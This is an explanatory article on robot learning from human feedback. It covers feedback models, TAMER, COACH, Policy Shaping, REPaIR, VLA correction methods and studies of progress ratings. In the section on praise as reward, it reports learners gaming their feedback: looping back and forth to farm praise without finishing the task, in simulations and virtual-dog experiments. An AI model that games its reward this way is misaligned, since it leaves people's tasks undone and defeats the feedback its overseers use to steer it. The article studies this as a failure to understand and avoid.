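# How robots learn from partial, contradictory and self-correcting human feedback

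## What people tell robots, and why one signal can mean several things

Robot learning from human feedback is the branch of robotics in which a robot changes its behaviour in response to what people show it, tell it or do to it. A person may demonstrate a task, praise or criticise an attempt, pick the better of two attempts, push the arm, take over the controls or talk to the robot. Engineers rely on these signals because it is hard to specify in advance everything people want from a robot in a home or factory. But the signals are seldom complete, and a robot could usually interpret a single one in several ways.

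A robot carries a mug from a kitchen counter to a shelf, and the person watching says, "Nice and steady, but not there." The robot could keep the whole motion and end it at another shelf. It could keep only the speed, and treat the path, the grip and the height of the lift as still open. Or it could change everything after the grasp, since the arm was heading for the wrong place from the moment it lifted the mug. The comment is consistent with all three interpretations, and each would lead the robot to behave differently next time. Then the person adds, "No, wait, the shelf was right, it's the wrong mug." This withdraws the objection to the shelf but presumably not the praise, and the error is now the robot's choice of mug, which it made before lifting anything.

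Feedback can be about the means, which is how the robot carries out a task (its speed, path, force or care), or the end, which is the result the task is meant to achieve. "Steady" concerns the means and "not there" the end, but the two are not independent. *Agentic Robotics* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar job, placing a cup in a closed cabinet, in which opening the cabinet is a choice about the task, finding a path for the arm is motion planning, and regulating the grip is control. A step that makes sense as a plan may have no feasible motion. Even "same motion, different shelf" is an instruction a robot can't follow literally, because a different shelf needs a different path.

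### Partial, contradictory and self-correcting feedback

Partial feedback covers only some aspects or moments of what the robot did. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık gives the example of someone who tells a robot to cut a künefe, a syrupy pastry, into larger slices but doesn't mention the syrup. Bıyık treats the choice of topic as information too, since people tend to comment on what matters to them. But the person could also have left out the syrup because it was fine or because they didn't notice it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses the same ambiguity in demonstrations. If a demonstrator seems to have ignored some property of the task, they may not care about it, or the demonstrations may happen not to show that they do, so the robot names the properties it is unsure about and asks.

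Contradictory feedback contains opposing signals, given either at once or over time. A comment like "Nice and steady, but not there" becomes contradictory when the robot has to reduce it to one score.

Self-correcting feedback replaces an earlier signal. "No, wait, the shelf was right" is a repair, an utterance that revises an earlier one or corrects the listener's understanding of it. The person has said which of the two signals to drop, and a robot that averages them ignores that information.

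### Why signals seem to clash

Sometimes the cause is noise, as when the person presses the wrong button or looks away. More data helps, because random errors tend to average out. But it is easy to blame noise too soon. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of people's reactions to robot errors outside the laboratory, found that people often volunteered information through reactions that looked noisy, and that these reactions changed as people revised their idea of the robot.

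When a person changes their mind, averaging their old and new feedback does harm, because the old feedback no longer holds. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked for such changes in recordings of 50 people who had scored a learning agent moment by moment in three simulated games. They plotted short clips of the agent's behaviour so that similar clips lay close together, then coloured each clip by its score. Neighbouring clips often had very different scores, though this was less clear in bowling, the simplest game. Ji and Chen attribute this to people rewarding exploration early on and expecting results later. The plot would look much the same if the evaluators had been tired or distracted, so it is better evidence of inconsistent scoring than of its cause. To limit the effect of these changes, Ji and Chen compare clips only within windows of about five seconds, when a person's standard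 has little time to change.

The person may also be judging two aspects at once, as with the mug. The praise and the complaint no longer conflict once the robot applies the praise to how it did the task and the complaint to the result. Physical signals raise the same problem, because one push on an arm changes many things at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) avoids this by having people move an object in the scene while the robot's motion stays fixed, so the correction can only be about that object.

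Feedback can also seem contradictory because the robot lacks a concept that the person is using. For example, a person may praise a robot for carrying one mug to the upper shelf, then criticise it for carrying another there, because the second mug belongs elsewhere. If the robot cannot tell the mugs apart, more scores will not resolve the contradiction until it learns to distinguish them, which is a research problem of its own. The person may also know facts that no camera can supply. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) points out that a user may know an object's history or function, so a clash between the user's words and the robot's view need not mean that either is wrong.

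### Scoring behaviour with features and weights

Most methods for interpreting such signals use the same few terms. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. Here, that means every position of the arm and the mug from the grasp to the release. A policy is the function the robot uses to choose its action in each situation. Policies are often probabilistic. With the mug halfway across the kitchen, a policy might send the arm toward the upper shelf three times in four and toward the lower shelf otherwise.

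A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory. Give the robot two of them: steadiness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and "ends on the lower shelf", which is 1 or 0. A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour, and the robot tries to maximise the score. In a linear reward function each feature has a reward weight, and the score of a trajectory $\xi$ is the sum of weights times features:

$$R(\xi) = w_1\,\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\,\phi_2(\xi)$$

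Suppose the person wants the lower shelf for now, with a weight of 3, and gives steadiness a weight of 2. Attempt A, a steady carry (0.9) to the upper shelf, scores 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0 = 1.8. Attempt B, a jerky carry (0.4) to the lower shelf, scores 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 1 = 3.8. The remark "nice and steady, but not there" was about attempt A, and each half of it refers to a different term in the sum. A bare thumbs-down for A doesn't show which term is at fault, so the robot could wrongly lower the weight on steadiness.

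The value of a state is the reward the robot can expect from then on if it follows its current policy. (*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) gives the usual definition in full; it also discounts later rewards.) If the robot is halfway across the kitchen and its policy picks the lower shelf one time in four, the value of that state is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, leaving steadiness aside. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in the same state. Turning to the lower shelf brings 3, so its advantage is 3 − 0.75 = 2.25. Turning to the upper shelf brings 0, so its advantage is −0.75. If the robot improves until it picks the lower shelf nine times in ten, the value rises to 2.7 and the advantage of the same correct turn falls to 0.3. People's praise often fades similarly as a robot improves, which is one reason to read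 praise as a report of advantage.

Najar and Chetouani also separate evaluative feedback, which judges behaviour without showing a better alternative, from corrective feedback, which tells the robot what it should have done. "Not there" is evaluative because it rules out one shelf without naming another. Their survey lists four places where any signal can enter the learning process: the reward function, the value function, the policy or the current decision. If "not there" changes only the current decision, the robot moves the mug but learns nothing it can use later.

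### The person as a noisily rational chooser

To work back from a person's signals to the weights, a robot needs some model of how people produce signals. The standard one is the noisily rational chooser, also called Boltzmann-rational: better options are exponentially more likely to be chosen. If a person chooses from a set of options $C$, the probability of option $c$ is

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

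β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high β they always take the best option.

With two options, this becomes the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. For the two mug attempts and β = 1, the person prefers B with probability $e^{3.8}/(e^{3.8}+e^{1.8})$, or about 88%. A less reliable person, with β = 0.5, prefers B 73% of the time.

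To learn the weights, the robot works backwards from the person's choices. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the weights are 2 for steadiness and 3 for the lower shelf, as above. Under the second, they are 4 and 1, so A scores 3.6, B scores 2.6, and the person would choose B just 27% of the time. If the person chooses B, the probability that the shelf matters more rises by Bayes' rule from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. A second choice of the same kind raises it to 91%.

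The Bradley-Terry model handles errors on near-ties much better than other mistakes. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses two simulated teachers. One follows Bradley-Terry and errs mostly on close comparisons. The other reverses a fixed share of its labels, 10% or 15%, on easy and hard comparisons alike, which produces labels that no reward function can explain. Human errors can be systematic as well as random, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) cites some methods that model systematic errors and others in which the robot flags input that none of its hypotheses can explain.

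### Pushes, words and silence as choices

In 2020 three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley extended this model from comparisons to almost anything a person does around a robot. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed two steps. First, work out which options the person was choosing from, including options nobody listed. Then translate each option into robot trajectories, because the reward function can score a trajectory and cannot score a sentence or a shove. After that the formula above applies unchanged. For the mug it comes out roughly like this:

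| What the person does | Options the person had | Trajectory the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the carry | Every possible trajectory | The one shown |
| Compares two attempts | Those two attempts | The preferred attempt |
| Pushes the arm | Every possible push at that moment | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | The motion so far, then standing still |
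| Stays silent | Switch it off, or do nothing | The motion the robot was about to make |
| Says "not there" | Everything the person might have said | Any trajectory that fits the words |
| Scolds | Praise or scold | The trajectory the person had expected |

Silence counts as evidence here because the person could have used the switch. This inference depends on the assumption that the person was watching. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that the robot may be wrong about an implicit set of options, since nobody observes it.

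The options also determine whether a signal can teach the robot anything about the goal. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a small grid on which a robot has to reach a goal without crossing a rug. Every correction in the example still leads to the goal, so the robot learns about the rug but not about the goal. When they translate a push into a new path, they also keep both endpoints fixed. If a person pushed the arm towards the lower shelf to mean "put it there", the robot would therefore learn to take a detour to the upper shelf.

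The method is useful for interpreting words because it takes into account what the person did not say. A robot told "not there" could fully comply by never putting the mug down, but a person who wanted that would have said "stop".

Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities, assuming that each signal depends on the person's reward function and not on the other signals. This works well enough for "nice and steady" and "not there", but badly for a repair. If "not there" makes the lower shelf three times as likely as the upper one, and "the shelf was right" is equally strong evidence for the upper shelf, the two cancel when multiplied. The robot returns to even odds, even though the person has just made clear that the upper shelf was right.

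### Vision-language-action models and how people correct them in 2026

Much of this theory assumes a robot with a short list of features, but many current robots have no such list. They run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that developers start from a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot data. The first VLA was Google's RT-2, and most of the recent ones have 3 to 7 billion parameters. A VLA is a policy in the sense above, usually one that outputs a short run of future actions at a time. It has no separate weight for "steady" that a person could increase.

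The usual way to correct a VLA is to train it on more demonstrations from the target robot. Recap, a method from Physical Intelligence, adds human corrections and the robot's own attempts. During training, the policy also receives a measure of how much better than expected each action turned out. Kadam and Parsa report that Recap more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of its tasks. The company's newer model, *π0.7* (2026), accepts prompts about how to do a task as well as what to do, such as a desired speed or an image of how the next step should finish.

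Telling a VLA in words how to move better often fails. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) reports that, in tests of publicly available models, such corrections rescued fewer failed episodes than letting the robot try again. According to *RoboThink* (2026), the corrections fail because an ordinary policy has never learned what feedback on its motion means.

Other researchers leave the network as it is and adjust its output. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) converts one sentence into a brief nudge to the robot's actions. In simulation, on tasks like those the model had trained on, the nudges recovered 65 of 139 failures. Some of these recoveries may have been luck, since the study did not compare nudges with plain retries. On one task, putting a mug in a microwave, replaying the nudge in all 50 episodes fixed 5 of the 9 failures but caused 8 of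 the 41 successes to fail. The method can repair only errors of magnitude, such as a grasp that stops too high. In over 70% of the failing instructions, the robot had the wrong target or no workable plan, and a nudge cannot convey a correction such as "the other bowl".

*OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) combines a takeover, in which the person briefly takes full control, with a sentence such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". It uses both because the motion alone doesn't show which property mattered and the sentence lacks the physical detail. The system turns them into a rule for when the correction applies and what to penalise, then uses that rule to choose among the actions the VLA proposes. With five to eight corrections per task, average progress on real-world tasks rose from 35.1% to 61.0%.

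## Praise and criticism as reward or as a comment on current behaviour

The simplest feedback a person can give a robot is a number, such as +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". The robot can treat that number as a reward and try to collect as much as possible, or treat it as a comment on what it has just done. Most of the research on this choice dates from 2008 to 2021 and used simulated agents and small robots. The methods are now mainly of historical interest, but later systems built on their ideas and shared some of their problems.

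### Collecting praise without finishing

Suppose the mug is three steps from the shelf. The person says "good" (+1) after each step towards the shelf, adds double praise (+2) when the mug is in place, and says a mild "no" (−0.5) after any step back. A robot that goes straight there earns 5 points, and then the feedback ends. But each time it steps back and comes forward again, it gains half a point, so a hundred detours earn it an extra 50. If the robot values future praise nearly as much as praise now, its best plan is to step back and forth in front of the shelf forever.

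Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. The robot returns to where it started and has earned a positive total on the way. If the steps of the loop receive feedback $f_0, f_1, \dots, f_n$, the loop pays when

$$f_0 + \gamma f_1 + \dots + \gamma^n f_n > 0$$

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that scales down each later reward.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues found such loops in two small video games in *Policy Shaping* (2013). When their simulated teacher gave rare or unreliable feedback, a learner that added praise to the game's own reward could repeat the same moves endlessly. In Frogger, they had to cut the value of praise to a single point to prevent this looping. In Pac-Man, the learner moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost came near.

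Treating praise as reward also makes the learning fragile. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) point out that a robot that learns this way would be expected to drop a behaviour once the praise for it stops. A robot that took praise as information about what is worth doing could continue after the teacher leaves.

### How people use praise

A careful teacher could break the loop by praising only the finished task, or by punishing each step back as heavily as they praise a step forward. To find out whether teachers do this, Ho and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs. Ho, Littman and colleagues' *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) reports the first two experiments. Ho, Cushman and colleagues' *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) reports the full series, including those two.

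The dog moved on a grid of nine tiles. Its task was to follow a path to a house in four moves without entering the garden, which covered four of the tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single moves, every one by a different dog. They used a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). They also said which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to no feedback, so the researchers could tell whether a loop back to the same tile gave a net reward by each participant's own standard. Feedback from 36 of the 39 participants created at least one such rewarding loop. A six-move loop up the path and back through the garden gave the dog 1.20 points on average.

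The second experiment tested whether people reward every good move early on and stop once the dog has learned. The dog improved on a fixed schedule, whatever the participant did. After two perfect days, the circuit still earned 0.67 points. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the total fell to 0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, though people were still rewarding the correct steps along the path.

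In the third experiment the dogs actually learned. Its three versions, with 180 participants each, used six learning algorithms. Four maximised reward, and two treated the feedback as evidence of which behaviour the teacher wanted. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the last two consistently went into the house. Dogs using the other four walked around collecting praise. Their teachers could see this but did not reduce the rewards for intermediate steps. A simulated teacher with suitable incentives could train all six algorithms, so the failure came from a mismatch between how people teach and how reward-maximising algorithms learn. Replacing the dog with a four-year-old boy produced the same pattern.

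The participants were paid online volunteers teaching a very simple task, and people may speak differently to a robot arm in their own kitchen. Still, the result is good evidence that people do not naturally design their praise for a learner that maximises it. In related work, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (*Punishment*) found that people expect a punishment that sends a message but causes the recipient no loss to work as well as one that causes a loss.

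### TAMER and the predicted score

One early answer was to stop the robot from planning ahead. Knox and Stone, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), set out a framework called TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. It has three steps, which a University of Texas at Austin project page describes in outline:

1. People react late, typically by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so the robot spreads each score over the actions it took in that window.
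2. It adjusts a model of the person's scores. If the model predicted 2 for an action and the person gave 1, the prediction moves part of the way down to 1.
3. It takes the action with the highest predicted score and ignores everything that might follow.

In reinforcement learning terms the discount factor is 0, so the robot no longer has a reason to repeat the loop. A robot standing at the shelf compares +2 for putting the mug down with −0.5 for stepping back, and puts it down. The person has to think ahead for the robot. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) described a first successful method for learning from human reward that also takes future reward into account, which demands less of the trainer when it works. But TAMER still did better on many complex tasks.

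*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) shows a different weakness of TAMER: rewarding a correct action can make the robot stop doing it. The researchers used many rapid rewards to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove forward after they rewarded it once for staying.

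To see how praise can have this effect, suppose the rapid rewards had raised the prediction for staying to 5, while the prediction for driving forward was 3. If the model moves 60% of the way towards each new score, a single +1 lowers the prediction for staying to 2.6, and the robot drives forward instead. People often give less praise as a learner improves, so a method that treats weaker praise as a lower score will tend to make the robot forget what it has learned.

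### COACH and praise relative to current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that praise indicates how an action compares with what the robot usually does, which is the advantage defined in the previous section. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), builds on standard actor-critic methods, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. COACH replaces the critic with the person giving feedback.

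After an action $a$ in state $s$, the robot receives feedback $f$ and changes the parameters θ of its policy by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The last term is the direction in which the parameters move to make that action more likely. Positive feedback moves them that way, negative feedback moves them the opposite way, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a policy stores one preference number for each of two shelves and picks the lower shelf 25% of the time. With α = 0.5, a single +1 for the lower shelf raises its probability to 41%. If the robot already chose that shelf 90% of the time, the same praise would raise the probability to 91%. Praise for an action never makes that action less likely, so the single reward that caused a problem for TAMER does no harm here.

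The update also has a mathematical justification. If the person's feedback equals the advantage, each update on average moves the policy in the direction that increases its expected reward, and learning settles on a policy that no small change can improve.

If feedback is a comment on the robot's current behaviour, a person can praise an action one week and criticise it the next without contradiction. Suppose putting a mug on the wrong shelf is worth 0, banging it down on the right shelf is worth 6, and placing it there gently is worth 10. At first the robot chooses the wrong shelf half the time and bangs the mug down on the right one the other half, so its average is 3. Later it places the mug gently nine times in ten and bangs it down otherwise, so its average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Banging the mug down would then draw praise at first, because 6 is above the robot's average, and criticism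 later, because 6 is below it.

| Action | Worth | Advantage at first (average 3) | Advantage later (average 9.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong shelf | 0 | −3 | −9.6 |
| Right shelf, with a bang | 6 | +3 | −3.6 |
| Right shelf, gently | 10 | +7 | +0.4 |

The person praises the bang while it is an improvement and criticises it once the robot can do better. If the robot kept one running score for the bang, the +3 and −3.6 would nearly cancel, as if the person were undecided. COACH correctly makes the bang more common in the first period and rarer in the second. Because a policy's advantages average to zero in every state, a robot that has settled into a loop can expect no net praise for staying in it.

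### Do people really report the advantage?

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with another virtual dog. They told participants that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a yellow tile without crossing green ones. For two rounds the dog behaved accordingly. In the third round every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green tiles but is longer than necessary. Participants therefore judged the same first step, and only the dog's history differed. On a scale from −50 to 50, their average rating was +9.8 for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for dogs that had been alright and −10.8 for dogs that had been good.

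So the same step drew praise or criticism depending on what the dog had done before. Feedback clearly depends on current behaviour, but the advantage is only a rough model of how. A dog that had always taken the "alright" route had an advantage of zero, yet it received the lowest average score, although the difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not significant. Perhaps those participants were annoyed that the dog had not improved. The other experiments also depart from the theory, since people kept rewarding a dog that had been perfect for seven days.

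A person can report an advantage only if they know how the robot usually behaves. Ho and colleagues' second experiment suggests that people can judge this well. Participants rated the dog's ability each day, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Their ratings of its improvement were much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44.

### Training a robot in under two minutes

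For the physical demonstration, MacGlashan and colleagues used a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot with a camera. It chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer scored it using a game controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. Nobody can judge decisions separately at that speed, so the team added two mechanisms. The robot applied each score to the decision it had made six steps earlier, or about 0.2 seconds, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It also kept an eligibility trace, a fading record of its recent decisions, so that a score affected earlier decisions too, though less strongly. The trace lost half its strength in under half a second for +1 and −1, but took almost four minutes to do so for +4, which let the trainer reward a whole sequence at once.

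The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. Two were composites. In one, the trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and gave a reward of +4 when it arrived. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but neither composite. The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and knew how the algorithm worked, and the researchers had designed the image features by hand for the ball and cylinder. The demonstration therefore shows that an expert can teach such a robot quickly, but not that a newcomer could.

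### When the person gives a different kind of feedback

COACH's guarantee holds if the person reports advantages, but people may not do that. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, by Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), also examines two other kinds of feedback. In reward feedback, the person scores only the immediate benefit of an action. In policy feedback, they give 1 if the action is the one they had in mind and 0 otherwise. Shah and colleagues found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy under both, because it ignores the discount factor. In one of their examples, going left gives a reward of 4 now and 10 a step later, while going right gives 10 at once. Going left is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as though it were always 1.

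Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and does not let the trace fade within an attempt. They proved that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, at least to a policy that small changes do not immediately improve. In a simulation on a ten-by-ten grid, E-COACH did well with all three kinds, while TAMER struggled with reward feedback and, in this test, with advantage feedback.

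The proof for policy feedback assumes that feedback is consistent and that a perfect robot earns one point per step forever. The task must therefore never finish, or the robot must keep earning points after it has finished. If the task ends when the mug is on the shelf, the points stop too, and a robot that maximises them can again do better by stepping back and forth.

### How far to trust the teacher

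Everything so far assumes that "good" means good. Griffith and colleagues treated feedback as a noisy label instead. In their approach, Policy Shaping, each "right" or "wrong" is evidence about whether an action is the best one in that situation, and the label is correct with probability $C$. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

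$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C$ = 0.8, three "rights" and one "wrong" for the lower shelf give Δ = 2 and a 94% probability that it is the correct choice. With $C$ = 0.55, for a teacher who is right only slightly more often than chance, the same labels give 60%. The robot multiplies the probability from the labels by the probability it has learned from its own experience. If that experience favoured the upper shelf by 70% to 30%, and the labels favour the lower one by 94% to 6%, the normalised product gives the lower shelf 87%.

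Griffith and colleagues tested Policy Shaping with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. On a scale where 0 is the score of a learner without feedback and 1 is the best possible score, Policy Shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger when the teacher gave correct feedback on every action. The best rival in each game scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher labelled only half the actions and got 80% of those right, Policy Shaping still did best in Frogger, but a rival did better in Pac-Man.

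Policy Shaping does not estimate the teacher's reliability, $C$, so the designer has to set it beforehand. Too low a value wastes good advice, and too high a value risks a poor policy when feedback is scarce. The method also adds up labels from different periods as if the person had applied the same standard throughout. If the person praised the bang ten times while it was an improvement, ten later criticisms only bring the robot back to 50%.

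Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, tried to work out the reliability from experience. Their algorithm, REPaIR, needs a correct reward function for the finished task and uses it to check comments on the individual steps:

1. After each attempt, the robot notes its actions, the feedback on each and the total reward.
2. For each combination of situation, action and feedback, it remembers the highest total of any attempt that included it.
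3. It places that total on a scale from 0 to 1, between the lowest and the highest of these remembered totals. The result is its trust in praise for the action. For criticism, it subtracts the result from 1.
4. It keeps feedback it trusts, reverses feedback it trusts very little and ignores the rest.

If the remembered totals range from −10 to 90 and the person criticises a turn that was part of the 90-point attempt, trust in the criticism is 0, so the robot counts it as praise. That is sensible if the person misjudged what the arm can reach. But REPaIR can correct such mistakes only because it assumes that the reward function specifies the right goal. If the function names the upper shelf and the person says "not there" because they want the lower one, REPaIR will count the objection as praise.

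In a simulated sorting task without a human teacher, Policy Shaping performed as well or better with REPaIR for most settings of $C$, regardless of how often the feedback was wrong. Adding REPaIR to two methods based on TAMER usually improved performance when feedback was poor, but reduced it in at least half the settings when feedback was perfect. On a real arm learning to grasp a cup, the feedback came from a camera system rather than a person, and the system lost track of the cup in some positions. REPaIR had the highest average score over five runs, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

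### From buttons to neural networks

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to use neural networks. The agent learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from raw images with 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. It stored each comment, along with the actions leading up to it, in a replay buffer so that they could be reused in later training.

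Reusing old feedback fits poorly with the idea behind COACH, because each comment was about the policy the robot had at the time. Arumugam and colleagues partly compensate by weighting each stored action by how likely it is now compared with when the robot took it. In the mug example, the bang fell from 50% of the robot's choices to 10%, so replayed praise for it counts a fifth as much. But it still counts as praise, even though the person would by then be criticising the bang.

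Later work built on TAMER's central idea, a learned model of human judgement. Arumugam and colleagues describe the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues as inspired by TAMER. That method learns a reward model from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Unlike TAMER, it then uses that model with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which maximises reward over the long run and may need millions of steps. Physical Intelligence's Recap still uses the advantage, COACH's central quantity.

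### Silence, and a bare "bad"

COACH treats silence as feedback of 0 and makes no update, whether the person was content, undecided or out of the room. Yet silence can be informative if the robot has learned the trainer's habits. MacGlashan and colleagues mention an earlier method, SABL, that learns how often a trainer gives explicit praise or criticism. Suppose a trainer criticises 80% of mistakes but praises only 20% of correct actions. If the robot started with a 50% estimate that an action was correct, silence should raise that estimate to 80%. With a trainer who praises 80% of correct actions and criticises only 20% of mistakes, silence should lower it to 20%. As training goes on, people praise good behaviour less, so silence becomes more likely to mean that the action was correct. A robot with a fixed model of its trainer would miss this change.

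Spoken feedback can be just as ambiguous. When Ho and colleagues grouped the participants in their first experiment by how they used the slider, 15 of the 39 rewarded moves in the right direction, so "good" meant "that was the right move". Another 16 rewarded any move onto a path tile, even one leading away from the house, so "good" meant something like "you're allowed to be there". People have the same difficulty with each other. Mott and Solomon (2025) compared punishments directed at a person with punishments directed at an action. When recipients mistook one for the other, predictions of their behaviour followed what they believed the punishment was about.

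When a robot receives feedback only as a number, the timing largely determines which behaviour the feedback changes. Suppose the arm turns towards the upper shelf, carries the mug there steadily for three seconds and sets it down gently, and the person says "bad" because it is the wrong shelf. With the settings from the TurtleBot demonstration, the robot assigns nearly all the blame to the gentle release and less than 1% as much to the turn towards the shelf. With the slower trace, it spreads the blame about equally over the turn, the release and every moment of the steady carry between them. Neither setting discourages the choice of shelf without also discouraging the careful handling.

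## When the motion and the result get different verdicts

A single score for a whole attempt doesn't show whether the motion or the result was at fault. Two scores could, if people judge the motion and the result separately. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary score from 0 to 100 with a rating of progress, the percentage of the task the robot has completed so far. Ideally, progress depends only on the current state of the task, so a mug on the right shelf counts as 100 whether the robot carried it there smoothly or dropped it twice on the way.

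### Five attempts at making tea

In the main experiment, participants watched recordings of a robot arm steeping tea, a job with six sub-tasks that included picking up objects, pouring and stirring. One group of 18 people rated progress and another group of 18 gave scores. They did so 15 times per recording, or 20 times for the longest one. Their average ratings at the last step were:

| Attempt | What the robot did | Progress | Score |
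|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Made no mistakes | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Imperfect | Dropped the cup onto the table instead of setting it down carefully | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Corrected | Missed the stirrer, stirred without it for a while, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Unaware | Missed the stirrer and never went back | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Failure | Dropped the cup at the beginning | 23.4 | 91.0 |

Final progress was about 90 in all three completed attempts, but the scores varied with how cleanly the robot had worked. The failed attempt still ended with a score of 91. Yu and colleagues interpret the score as a rating of the most recent movement, which was going well again by then. A robot that received only the final scores would rank the failed attempt above the one in which it dropped the cup onto the table but finished the job. The feedback "Nice and steady, but not there" similarly describes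 a good motion with a poor result.

However, the score does not rate the motion alone. It fell to 23.1 in the "unaware" attempt, presumably because stirring without a stirrer achieves nothing, even if the motion is smooth. A robot could therefore use progress to judge the result, but it could not assume that the score was about the motion.

Raters also agreed more about progress than about scores. In the failed attempt, the standard deviation between raters averaged 15.6 points for progress and 28.3 for scores. Progress varied less in the other three flawed attempts too, although in two of them the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The disagreement over the failed attempt's scores probably arose before the last step, where the middle half of the scores spanned only 10 points, compared with 17.5 for progress. Perhaps raters differed over how long the dropped cup should lower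 the robot's score.

Another 40 online participants rated three shorter tasks, which brought the online total to 76. Rating progress took them about 22 minutes and scoring took 23, and the effort they reported did not differ significantly.

Yu and colleagues then set up a robot arm in a university lobby and asked 40 passers-by to pour a topping onto ice cream with a game controller. Each person watched a replay of their own attempt, which paused ten times so they could give both ratings. Most attempts succeeded, and a cut-off of 90 on the final progress rating separated the failures from the successes. The ratings varied by 11.6 points for progress and 25.5 for scores, but each person was rating a different attempt, so this is weaker evidence of agreement than the tea experiment provided.

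Some of the gap between the two ratings must come from the instructions, since the researchers told people what each rating meant. The experiments are good evidence that people can separate completion from quality when asked, but they don't establish whether people do so unprompted.

### Preferences between equal results

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) gave people more freedom. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks for a robot arm and ran two policies one after the other, without knowing which was which. They gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, picked the one they preferred on any grounds they liked, and explained the choice in writing.

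In 11% of RoboArena's 612 paired evaluations, or roughly 67, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores. The evaluator either preferred one policy when the scores were equal or preferred the policy that made less progress.

The written comments help explain why. Atreya and colleagues published seven comments about pairs with equal scores, and five are about how the robot behaved. One evaluator preferred a policy that succeeded on the first try to one that dropped the object and had to pick it up again. Another contrasted "decisive motions" with a success that came "by chance after multiple attempts". The other two comments are about the result. In one, both policies took an object out of a bowl and earned full marks, and the evaluator preferred the policy that put it on the table beside the bowl, calling this "more natural".

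The 11% therefore includes some differences in the result that the progress score was too coarse to capture. It also leaves out cases where evaluators judged the motion and the result differently but their preference and progress scores still agreed. If one policy puts the mug on the right shelf with a bang and the other carries it smoothly to the wrong shelf, the evaluator will probably prefer the first and also give it a higher progress score. The second policy's better motion is then recorded only if the evaluator mentions it in the comment.

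### Could the disagreement be noise?

The 11% could be noise, judging by its size alone. In *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026), two people compared the same 200 pairs of robot attempts and disagreed on 12%. Judging only the result is easier. In *PROVE* (2026), two annotators judged whether a robot had completed its task and agreed on 95.4% of 1,000 attempts.

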